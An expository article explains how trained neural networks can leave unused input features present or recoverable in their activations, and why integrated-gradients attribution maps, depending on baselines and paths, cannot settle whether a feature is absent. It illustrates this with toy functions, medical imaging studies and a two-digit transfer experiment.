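# Feature suppression in trained neural networks and its detection with integrated gradients

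## What it means for a network to ignore part of its input

A neural network trained to tell cats from dogs receives the whole photograph, including the sofa under the cat or the lawn under the dog. That background could help it tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, even though it isn't trained to do so. Training may reduce how strongly the network represents or responds to a property of its input, such as whether the scene is indoors. This reduction is called feature suppression.

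Whether a network ignores part of its input matters in practice because people reuse networks. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, start from this case: Alice trains the cat-and-dog network and hands it to Bob, who adapts it to sort indoor scenes from outdoor ones. If dogs mostly pose outdoors and cats indoors, Alice's training has already done much of Bob's work. The case is harder when animal and setting are unrelated, with as many cats on lawns as on sofas. A feature is any property of the input, such as the animal's species, an object's colour or the value of one pixel, and it is task-irrelevant if it carries no information about the training labels. The setting is then task-irrelevant for Alice. Her network doesn't need it to classify the animals, and it is unclear whether Bob can still recover it from her network.

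### Layers, weights and reuse

A network computes its output in stages called layers. The first layer receives the image as a list of numbers, one or three per pixel. Each unit in the layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The results, called activations, feed the next layer, which repeats the procedure with different weights, and so on until the last layer turns the final activations into an output. In this example, the output is a score that is high for dogs and low for cats. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe everything before the last layer as a backbone that builds up a representation of the image. The last layer then determines which parts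 of that representation affect the prediction.

Nobody picks the weights by hand. They start as random numbers. Alice runs labelled photographs through the network and computes a training loss, a single number that grows as the outputs stray from the labels. For each weight her software works out a gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up a little. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch of photographs, and repeats the whole thing thousands of times. (One can also take the gradient of the output with respect to a pixel: how far the dog score would move if that pixel got slightly brighter. Several attribution methods, which score each input for its part in an output, build on pixel gradients.)

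An untrained network already carries a good deal of information about its input, because its random weights mix the pixels into values that still vary with them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fed pictures of coloured, textured shapes to an untrained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and fitted a small classifier to the activations of one of its upper layers. The classifier identified the colour perfectly.

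The loss, moreover, concerns only the answer. It goes up if the lawn sways the dog score, so training pushes the lawn's effect on the score towards zero. It does not go up merely because some unit in the middle of the network responds to lawns. (Trainers often add a penalty on large weights, which complicates this.)

To reuse the network, Bob replaces Alice's last layer with a new one and trains it on his own indoor and outdoor labels. He freezes the other layers, keeping their weights at the values Alice left. He may instead freeze only the early layers and retrain several of the later ones, which takes more computation. Either way, the layers he trains can use only the information that the frozen layers pass on.

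### Unused, absent and unrecoverable

Saying that Alice's network ignores the setting can mean three things. The setting is *unused* if the network's output does not depend on it, *absent* if the activations inside the network do not carry it, and *unrecoverable* if Bob, starting from Alice's network, cannot get it back. People easily confuse these meanings, and a network with two inputs is enough to show that they differ.

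Let *a* be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let *s* be +1 for outdoors and −1 for indoors. The single hidden layer has two units, *h*₁ = *a* + *s* and *h*₂ = *a* − *s*. Alice's output is *h*₁ + *h*₂. The *s* terms cancel, so the output is 2*a* both indoors and outdoors.

| Photograph | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Alice's output, *h*₁ + *h*₂ | Bob's output, ½*h*₁ − ½*h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog outdoors | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
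| Dog indoors | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Cat outdoors | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Cat indoors | −2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Alice's output never changes with the setting, and its gradient with respect to *s* is exactly zero, so the setting is unused. The hidden layer still encodes it, and each hidden unit responds to the setting as strongly as to the animal. The setting can also be recovered. Bob freezes the hidden layer, changes Alice's output weights from 1 and 1 to ½ and −½, and classifies every scene correctly. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) prove the general point with a simpler construction, in which a representation holds two independent quantities, M and Z, and the output depends only on the sign of Z. M can be read off exactly, but changing it never alters the output.

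Small changes to the toy give other combinations. Suppose training had driven the weights on *s* to zero, leaving *h*₁ = *h*₂ = *a*. Now the setting is absent from the hidden layer, and Bob does no better than a coin toss as long as he keeps that layer frozen. If he retrains it, the setting comes back, because the photograph contained it all along. So "unrecoverable" means little until one says which layers Bob retrains and how many examples he has. (With every layer unfrozen and plenty of examples, he could as well have trained from scratch.)

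If the network instead keeps the original weights and adds a ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero, the two dog photographs still give (2, 0) and (0, 2), but both cat photographs now give (0, 0). Alice's output is still 2 for dogs and 0 for cats, regardless of the setting. Information about the setting is partly lost, because Bob can still identify it in every dog photograph but has to guess for the cats, which gives him 75% accuracy if the four kinds of photograph are equally common.

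Real networks also end up in such in-between states. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) used images with two parts, a handwritten digit and a small photograph. Randomising the photograph at test time did not change accuracy, while randomising the digit reduced it to chance. The network therefore did not use the photograph, but the photograph's content was still partly readable in the earlier layers and faded in the later ones. A claim that a feature is absent must therefore also specify the layer.

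### How to test each claim

The direct test of whether a network uses a feature is to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Su and Zhang define a classifier as using a feature if forcing the feature to one value produces a different distribution of predictions from forcing it to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same step for checking whether the network uses a piece of information found inside it.

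The hard part is changing only one thing. In the toy example, flipping *s* is enough, but in a photograph someone has to change the background from outdoors to indoors without altering the dog. *AI alignment in medical imaging* (2026) uses an image generator to do this for medical scans. The generator produces a version of the scan with a different patient sex or race and, as far as it can, the same anatomy and signs of disease. Attribution is an easier substitute because it doesn't need an edited image. One common method is integrated gradients, which adds up the output's gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one.

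To test whether a feature is absent from a network's activations, researchers use a probe, a small separate model trained to read the feature from them. The probe's accuracy means little until it is compared with chance and with the accuracy of the same probe on an untrained network. Success shows that the feature is present, but failure is less conclusive. Su and Zhang give three possible reasons for failure: the activations lack the feature, the probe is too weak to extract it, or the sample is too small for the effect to show.

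A feature that accounts for little of the variance in a network's hidden layer can still matter a great deal to its output. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, discuss a network that learned to output two features, one easy and one hard, and got both right on new data. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for about 5%.

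To find out whether a feature is recoverable, one can retrain the network and measure its accuracy. Retraining only a simple last layer is the same as running a linear probe on the last hidden layer, so the two tests differ only when more layers are retrained. Often a feature is only partly recoverable. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), the researchers froze networks trained to find abnormalities in chest X-rays, then trained a new output to predict the patient's age. Its average error ranged from 11.3 to 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for giving everyone the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained on age from the start. This suggests that less than half of the age signal had survived in usable form.

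A network cannot use information that its activations do not carry, so a feature missing from a layer through which every signal must pass is also unused. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) therefore treats extractability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for use. An unused feature may still be present, so it is a mistake to infer from a blank attribution map that the feature is absent.

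Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, produced both outcomes in the same kind of small network. They trained autoencoders, which compress an input and then rebuild it, with an added penalty to stop one chosen feature from showing in their output. They scored the networks by AUROC, the probability that a random input with the feature gets a higher output than a random input without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

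When they froze the compressing half during this training, the score fell to 0.504, but restoring a single number, the constant added to that output, brought it back to 0.820. When they let the compressing half change as fast as the rest, the same repair failed, leaving the score at 0.501, and a linear probe of the hidden layer scored 0.511, down from 0.867. More flexible probes still found a trace of the feature. The two sets of networks look alike if judged only by their outputs.

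### Three views of what training does

Researchers disagree about which of these states training tends to leave behind, and about whether an attribution map can reveal it.

One view is that training suppresses the features a task does not need. Hermann and Lampinen found that they could read such features less accurately from trained image networks than from untrained ones, but still more accurately than chance.

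Others hold that unneeded features stay in the network but go unused. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. They then used its last hidden layer to predict which of 365 kinds of scene an image showed, with 31.03% accuracy compared with 1.37% for guessing.

Another view is that attribution maps cannot show whether a network ignores part of its input. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added a watermark to pictures of cats and dogs. Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, marked the watermark as important whether it had predicted the label in training, been unrelated to the label, or never appeared in training.

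Claims that a feature is suppressed and claims that it persists can both be true, because they use different baselines. Hermann and Lampinen compare a trained network with an untrained one, while Song and Shmatikov compare it with guessing. A probe whose accuracy drops from 60% to 40% during training, where guessing gives 4%, would support both claims. The scene network also started from layers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so some of its information about scenes may have come from that earlier training. Attribution is further complicated because a good model may use an input unrelated to the label to cancel noise in another input. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, but the term is unrelated to feature suppression.

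### What hangs on the difference

Bob has to choose a network to start from. He cannot determine from Alice's accuracy on cats and dogs whether her network retains information about the setting. An attribution map with a dark background is not enough either, because it explains the network's output, and Bob will discard the output layer.

A hospital or regulator faces the converse problem when a developer assures it that a diagnostic model does not use the patient's sex or race. Such attributes are easy to find inside these networks. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) recovered information about age, sex and race from frozen disease models across several kinds of medical image. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction* (2024), networks first trained to estimate breast density predicted the patient's self-reported race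 with 73.2% to 75.8% accuracy after retraining, compared with 86.7% for a network trained for that purpose.

Glocker and colleagues warn that a network does not necessarily use a feature just because it can predict that feature after its last layer is retrained. They imagine two tasks, sorting points by colour and sorting them by shape, that use the same two measurements but weigh them differently. With its last layer retrained, the colour model would sort the points by shape perfectly, even though shape has no bearing on colour.

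In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far encoding and linear use can diverge on 230,697 X-rays. A probe predicted the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but when they subtracted the linear trace of sex from the activations and retrained the classifiers that detect medical findings, the classifiers' AUROC fell by less than 0.001 on average. The probe AUROC for heart failure was lower, at 0.774, but removing its linear trace lowered the classifiers' AUROC the most, by 0.018.

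This supports only the claim that a linear classifier on top of these networks hardly relies on the linear trace of sex. The networks still hold information about sex, since a more flexible probe could read it after the subtraction with an AUROC of 0.97. Anyone with access to the activations could do the same.

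## How integrated gradients measures the importance of an input

In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to a pixel measures how much that pixel matters, because the gradient is the pixel's coefficient and is the same for every image. In a neural network, the gradient changes with the input and can be close to zero where the output levels off, so the gradient at one image can be a poor measure of how much a pixel contributed to the output.

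Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the failure with a network of one input and one ReLU, *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). Its output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays at 1. The gradient at *x* = 2 is therefore 0, which wrongly suggests that the input does not matter. Their method, integrated gradients, gives the input a score of 1, equal to the rise in output between *x* = 0 and *x* = 2.

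Researchers call this flattening saturation, and it is common in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled thirty photographs from black to full brightness and tracked an image classifier's score for its top class. For most of the photographs, the score had levelled off by about 20% of full brightness. In a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score for "reflex camera" slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so these pixels had large gradients even though they were unnecessary for the classification.

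### The formula and its computation

Researchers call the reference input at the start of the path the *baseline*. The score of input number *i* is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

Here *F* is the network's output as a single number, such as the score for one class. The actual input is *x*, and *x*ᵢ is one entry of it, such as the brightness of one pixel. The baseline is *x*′, with entries *x*′ᵢ. The number α marks a point on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the actual input (α = 1). The gradient of the output with respect to *x*ᵢ is ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ. The integral averages this gradient along the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the difference between *x*ᵢ and *x*′ᵢ.

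In the one-input example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½, so the input's attribution is ½ × 2 = 1.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over *m* evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(*x*) ≈ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × (1/*m*) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂*F*(*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ

With five points the example comes out at 0.8 instead of 1, and with 25 points at 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, whose output is highly nonlinear. There is a simple check. The exact scores of all inputs add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), so if the computed ones don't, the user should add points. (Passing the check only confirms the total. Errors in individual scores can still offset one another.)

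### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms, which are properties that any good attribution method should have. They took this approach because they had found no experiment that could distinguish flaws in an attribution method from flaws in the network or artefacts of editing the image.

We can check the total because integrated gradients satisfies *completeness*, the axiom that the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. As α grows, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of the gradient times the input's difference from its baseline value. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in output, and integrating each input's term gives its score, so the scores sum to the total change. The scores are therefore in the same units as the output. A score of 0.3 attributes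 an increase of 0.3 in the output to that input, and a negative score means that the input lowered the output.

*Sensitivity* has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients break this rule in the ReLU example. If the function does not depend on a variable, that variable must score zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, call this second requirement *dummy*. *Linearity* means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. *Symmetry* means that two interchangeable variables get the same score if they equal each other in the input and also in the baseline.

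*Implementation invariance* requires that any two networks that compute the same function get identical scores, however they compute it. Two versions of the toy network from the introduction, one with the setting unused and the other with it absent, both output 2*a*. Because integrated gradients depend only on the function from input to output, they are the same for both versions, for every photograph and every baseline, with zero for the setting. Bob therefore cannot use them to tell the two versions apart.

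Any route from baseline to input defines an attribution method, called a *path method*. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line used by integrated gradients is the only symmetric path. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the first claim is false as stated. It relies on a theorem about sharing the costs of a project, which assumes that more demand never lowers the cost, but a network's output can fall as an input grows. The claim can be repaired by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if the output never decreases on the way from baseline to input. They also note that other researchers had found other single paths that are symmetric. Integrated gradients therefore still satisfies the original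 axioms, but they don't uniquely determine it.

### Why a zero score does not show that an input is unused

Integrated gradients satisfies the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any input the function ignores. The gradient with respect to such an input is zero everywhere, so its score is zero for every baseline. Apart from numerical error, a nonzero score therefore proves that the function depends on the input. However, a function can also depend on an input that scores zero, as small example functions show.

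| Function | Baseline | Input | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ | Effect of changing *x*₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₂(1 − *x*₂) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | Output rises from 1 to 1.25 at *x*₂ = ½ |
| *x*₁*x*₂ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | ½ | ½ | Output falls from 1 to 0 at *x*₂ = 0 |
| *x*₁*x*₂ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | Output falls from 1 to 0 at *x*₂ = 0 |
| min(*x*₁, *x*₂) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | 1 | 0 | Output falls from 1 to 0 at *x*₂ = 0 |

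Take *x*₁ + *x*₂(1 − *x*₂) first. The gradient with respect to *x*₂ is 1 − 2*x*₂, which runs from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input. Its average is zero, so *x*₂ scores zero, although it affects the output at almost every point of the line. (The plain gradient at the input, −1, would have revealed the dependence.)

An input also scores zero when it equals its baseline value. For the product *x*₁*x*₂ at the input (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) makes both inputs rise together, so each gradient averages ½ and the two share the credit equally. If we change only the baseline, to (0, 1), then only *x*₁ varies along the path. The factor *x*₂ − *x*′₂ is now 1 − 1 = 0, so *x*₂ scores zero whatever its gradient is, and *x*₁ gets all the credit.

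The example of the minimum comes from Sundararajan and colleagues themselves. Along the line, *x*₂ stays three times as large as *x*₁, so it never determines the output and receives zero attribution. The Shapley value, from game theory, would give each input ½. It moves the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages the resulting changes in output over all orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

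The problem extends beyond tiny functions like these. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result about any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients. A user who sees only the scores cannot in general do better than random guessing at how the output responds to small changes in one feature of one input. The scores depend on the function's behaviour all the way from the input to the baseline, but the user wants to know only about its behaviour near the input. A flexible enough network can do almost anything near the input and compensate further out, so that the scores stay the same.

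That theorem is a worst-case result, because it requires a rule for interpreting the scores to work for every model in a rich class. Ordinary training may produce only the models in that class whose scores are easier to interpret. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on eight standard datasets, and they recommend testing the feature directly by changing it and repeating the test many times.

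### Black pixels and cancelled scores

The zero factor often matters in images, because the usual baseline is a black image. A black pixel in the photograph then has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0, so it scores zero whatever the network does with it. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird, where the bird's black pixels score zero. In an image of two white digits on a black background, only the strokes can have nonzero scores. A network may tell a 3 from an 8 partly by the gaps on the left-hand side of the 3, but those gaps are black, so they score zero.

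*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example of the problem. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is zero. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns that reading zero importance, even though it explains why the model predicts danger.

Adding up or averaging the scores over part of an image can hide the network's use of that part, even when each pixel's score is correct, because positive and negative scores cancel. For example, suppose the output is 5(*p*₁ − *p*₂), the contrast between two neighbouring pixels, and both pixels are white (1) against a black baseline (0). The scores are +5 and −5, so their mean is 0, yet blacking out *p*₂ alone would raise the output from 0 to 5.

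Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that grades diabetic eye disease, with negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores around their edges. This suggests that the network responds to the boundary. A signed average over a whole lesion would understate how much the network relies on the lesion. Scores can also cancel within one pixel when researchers add the scores of the three colour channels before taking the absolute value for display, as Sturmfels and colleagues and many others do.

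Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the absolute scores no longer add up to the change in output. Erratic scores of mixed sign, which would have cancelled, also raise the average. A region with a small signed mean and a large absolute mean may contain strong opposing effects or mostly noise, and it is impossible to tell which from the averages alone.

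### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that carries no signal and on which the network's score is close to zero. A near-zero score is not enough on its own, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope to bring its "elephant" score to zero, and importance scores measured against that photograph would partly reflect the alteration. For object recognition, they chose a black image.

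Sturmfels and colleagues tested alternative baselines on the image classifier Inception V4. One option is to set every pixel to black or white, whichever is farther from its actual value. No pixel then matches its baseline, but the result looks almost like a negative of the photograph and hardly represents missing information. A blurred copy represents missing information more intuitively, but blurring barely changes smooth areas, so they score low. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, but averaging over many draws smooths out this effect.

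The remaining option is to draw baselines from the training images and average the scores, a variant known as *expected gradients*. A black pixel can then get a nonzero score, because many training images are brighter at that spot. This variant converges more slowly, since the sum must cover many baselines as well as many points on each line. It can also still produce false zeros. In a linear model, expected gradients scores each pixel as its weight times the difference between its value and its training average, so a pixel whose value equals the average scores zero even if its weight is large.

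To compare these baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the top-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how fast the output fell. Uniform noise and training images did best in most of these tests. The blurred baseline did equally well when "removing" a pixel meant blurring it, so the ranking depended partly on how the test defined a missing pixel. Sturmfels and colleagues declined to name a best baseline.

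*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports results for different baselines on 500 ImageNet images, using a benchmark called DiffID, where higher is better. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an image of the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The variant that the paper proposes, which follows a different path, stayed between 0.314 and 0.345. The comparison comes from the same paper that proposes the variant, but the ordinary method's score nearly doubled when the baseline changed, which is reason enough to distrust a map made with one baseline.

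### Noise along the path

Integrated gradients was meant to avoid the problem of saturation by including the part of the path where the output is still changing. It also includes the part where the output is flat. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much each part contributes. Using three networks and 2,500 ImageNet images, they split the path at the point where the output had completed 90% of its total change. In Inception-v3, that point came, on average, 28% of the way along the path.

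By completeness, the signed scores from the rest of the path sum to only 10% of the change in output. But the sum of their absolute values was about 2.5 times that of the first stretch in Inception-v3, and about 1.8 times in the other two networks. The finished map therefore mostly reflects a part of the path where the output barely changes. Large gradients of opposite sign again cancel, this time across a whole image, so the output stays nearly flat even though they still contribute to the scores of individual pixels.

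Miglani and colleagues suggest a variant, Split IG, that stops at the 90% point. Its pixel rankings agreed better with the effect of removing pixels, and its scores changed less when they added slight noise to the image. They also advise plotting the output along the path before trusting a map. The choice between explaining the raw class score and the probability computed from it also matters, because a probability close to 1 shrinks the gradients on the flat stretch.

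Another remedy is to change the route. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, observed that the straight line brightens all pixels together and so passes through regions where irrelevant pixels have large gradients. Their method, Guided IG, recomputes the gradients at each step. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final brightness, it moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients towards the photograph. Pixels with large gradients stay unchanged until their gradients shrink or no other pixels are left. The scores remain complete, and a variable that does not affect the function's output still scores zero.

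Kapishnikov and colleagues used AUROC to compare the maps with outlines that people had drawn around the objects. On ImageNet with an Inception network and a black baseline, Guided IG scored 0.712 and the straight line 0.655. On retinal photographs, Guided IG scored only 0.619 against the straight line's 0.833, but forcing its path to rejoin the straight line at 20 points raised its score to 0.863. Agreement with human outlines shows that a map finds the object, but not necessarily that it finds what the network relied on. A better test for the present question uncovers only the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how well the network then performs. On that test, the version with 20 fixed points scored 0.546 and the straight line 0.499.

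Like standard integrated gradients, Guided IG gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals its baseline, because the pixel's value stays the same along the whole path. With a black baseline, this means every black pixel scores zero.

In a recent variant, *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average over baselines drawn from the straight line and prove that this is equivalent to weighting the points on the line unequally. With uniform sampling, the variance due to gradient noise falls to a third. Part of that reduction is only a change of scale, since the scores themselves fall by half when the gradient is constant. Uniform sampling also gives the most weight to gradients near the actual image, the part of the line that Split IG discards. Another variant weights each contribution by the square of its gradient, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients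 for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as the method most closely related to its own.

### What recent papers recommend

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on a universal baseline, and applied papers increasingly choose one to suit the question at hand. *FRInGe* (2026) warns that the baseline is "not a benign implementation detail". *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes having to choose as a possible advantage, because an explicit baseline states what the user is comparing the input with. It also cautions that an average state that never occurs in nature may mislead. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark built on molecules, keeps the all-zero baseline but first checks that all 14 of its networks predict "no pattern" on it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) want every study to report its baseline and path, because the scores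 have no meaning without them.

Medical papers go further and build the contrast into the baseline. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) compares microscope slides of tissue that contain a tumour with patches from slides that do not. It rejects a baseline of zeros, which may carry an unintended meaning, and the dataset average, which leans towards the more common class. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) describes an ideal baseline that yields a neutral prediction and differs from the patient's image only in the features responsible for the diagnosis. All the credit then goes to those features, because everything else matches the baseline and automatically scores zero, including any stray mark on the scan that the network may have learned to use.

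Testing whether a network ignores part of its input requires a baseline that changes that part. For an image of two digits, the baseline could be the same image with a different second digit. Pixels outside that digit are the same in both images, so they score zero, and by completeness the scores within it add up to the change in output that the swap produces. Running the network on both images gives the same total without any gradients, so integrated gradients adds only the division of that total among the pixels. One swap is not enough, because the output can depend on the second digit and still be the same for both images, just as *x*₂(1 − *x*₂) depends on *x*₂ but is zero at both *x*₂ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1. The test therefore needs several replacement digits.

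## An experiment with two digits and two unrelated tasks

Nobody knows exactly how often the dogs in Alice's photographs stand outdoors, or which pixels show the setting, so Mohamud and Brink built images in which they controlled both. Each image contains two digits side by side. Alice trains a network to name the left digit, and Bob reuses her network to name the right one. They use a single number to set how strongly the two labels are associated. The paper comes from a workshop held in December 2025 and appears in *Proceedings of UniReps* (2026), a volume of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research. The experiments are small, and all of them ran on Google Colab, an online service that rents out graphics processors.

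### A model with two inputs

Mohamud and Brink begin with a much simpler case, in which the input is two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Alice's label depends on *x*₁ and Bob's on *x*₂. The correlation between the two numbers is α, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Alice's network multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Bob receives only that sum, and he can only rescale it.

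At α = 0, Alice's trained weights are proportional to [1, 0]. Her sum then contains only *x*₁, so Bob cannot learn anything about *x*₂ by rescaling it, and his accuracy stays at chance. Even a weak correlation gives him some usable information, especially after fine-tuning (further training on his own labels).

There are two possible reasons why correlation helps Bob. Alice's sum may contain some *x*₂, or it may contain only *x*₁, which happens to resemble *x*₂. A least-squares version of the model separates these. (It is a simplification added here for illustration and does not come from Mohamud and Brink.) Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and let Alice predict *x*₁ itself instead of a label. She picks the weights that minimise

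E[(*x*₁ − *w*₁*x*₁ − *w*₂*x*₂)²] + *s*(*w*₁² + *w*₂²)

where E is the average over the data and *s* sets the size of a penalty on large weights. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations,

(1 + *s*)*w*₁ + α*w*₂ = 1

α*w*₁ + (1 + *s*)*w*₂ = α

and their solution is

*w*₁ = (1 + *s* − α²) / ((1 + *s*)² − α²)

*w*₂ = *s*α / ((1 + *s*)² − α²)

With no penalty, *w*₂ is 0 for every α below 1. Alice already has *x*₁, so *x*₂ adds nothing, however closely it tracks *x*₁. A penalty changes this because it applies to the squares of the weights, which makes two moderate weights cheaper than one large one. With *s* = 0.1 the results are:

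| α | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Correlation of Alice's output with *x*₂ | Same correlation without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.885 | 0.052 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

So in this example the penalty, not correlation alone, makes Alice keep Bob's feature. Keeping it hardly helps Bob. At α = 0.9, her output would have a correlation of 0.90 with *x*₂ even if she ignored *x*₂, and her weight of 0.225 on *x*₂ raises that only to 0.94. When two tasks are closely correlated, Bob's success is therefore weak evidence of what Alice's network has retained.

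Stopping training early works much like a penalty. Suppose Alice starts from zero weights and trains in small steps without a penalty. At α = 0.9, both weights grow at first because both inputs help to predict *x*₁. *w*₂ peaks at about 0.40, when *w*₁ is about 0.55, and then slowly falls back to 0. At α = 0, *w*₂ stays at 0. If it starts at a random value, training steadily shrinks it, because an unrelated input only adds noise to her prediction. In the image networks, training removes the effect of the unrelated input less thoroughly.

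### The images and the networks

The digits come from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in white on black, and SVHN, which contains digits cropped from street photographs of house numbers. Mohamud and Brink paired them in all four left-right combinations and named each dataset with the left side first, so an SVHN-MNIST image has a house-number digit on the left and a handwritten digit on the right. Alice's label is always the left digit and Bob's is always the right.

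The left digit of each image is drawn at random. With probability β, the right-hand image shows the same digit; otherwise, it is drawn at random regardless of digit. This makes β the correlation between the labels. The digit 7, for example, appears on each side with probability 1/10. Both sides show a 7 with probability β/10 + (1 − β)/100 = (9β + 1)/100. If the sides were independent, this probability would be 1/100, so the covariance is 9β/100. The variance for each side is 9/100, so the correlation is β.

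At β = 0, the right half of the image carries no information about the left digit, so it is irrelevant to Alice's task by construction. In her photographs, one can only guess whether the lawns and sofas are irrelevant. At β = 1, the two halves always show different images of the same digit.

Mohamud and Brink found that Bob's accuracy rises steadily with β, and they suggest that he "might just be lucky" in his choice of task. If Alice named every left digit correctly and her network kept nothing of the right half, Bob could repeat her answer and be right with probability 0.1 + 0.9β, which is 10% at β = 0, 55% at β = 0.5 and 100% at β = 1. Only accuracy above this baseline shows that her layers pass on something about the right digit.

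Alice uses either a fully connected or a convolutional network. In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit has its own weight for every pixel, so training can weaken the influence of the right half alone. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, to every patch of the image, so a filter that detects strokes on the left also detects them on the right. The network can discard the right half only in later layers that treat positions differently.

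Mohamud and Brink mostly used default settings, with little tuning. Their schedule lowers the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, from 0.3 to 0 along a cosine curve over 10 epochs (passes through the training data). In the basic experiment, Bob retrains only the output layer.

### What the attribution maps show

Mohamud and Brink applied integrated gradients to the convolutional networks, with a black image as the baseline, and looked first at sample images from each dataset. At β = 0, Alice's network made almost no use of the right half. At β = 1, it used both halves, most visibly when the right digit was handwritten and therefore easy to read.

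The researchers then took 1,000 images from each dataset, averaged the scores separately over the left and right halves of each image, and plotted histograms of the averages. For Alice's network, the left and right histograms were separate at β = 0 and overlapped at β = 1. They took the separation to mean that Alice used mostly her own features, and the overlap to mean that she also used Bob's.

Bob's maps are less tidy. At β = 0, his retrained network responded to the right digit but also kept most of its response to the left one, which is useless to him, and his two histograms overlapped. Mohamud and Brink attribute this to how little of the network he can adapt. The left digit strongly affects the activations from the frozen layers, and his output weights can only combine those activations. A combination that responds to the right digit will usually respond somewhat to the left one too.

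The accuracy of Alice's networks confirms, without any attribution, that they use the right half at β = 1. On SVHN-MNIST, her fully connected network classified the left digit correctly 77.74% of the time at β = 0 and 98.41% at β = 1. Since the house numbers had not become easier to read, the network must have been getting much of its answer from the handwritten digit beside them. On SVHN-SVHN, where the right half is only a second house number, accuracy rose from 78.89% to 88.24%.

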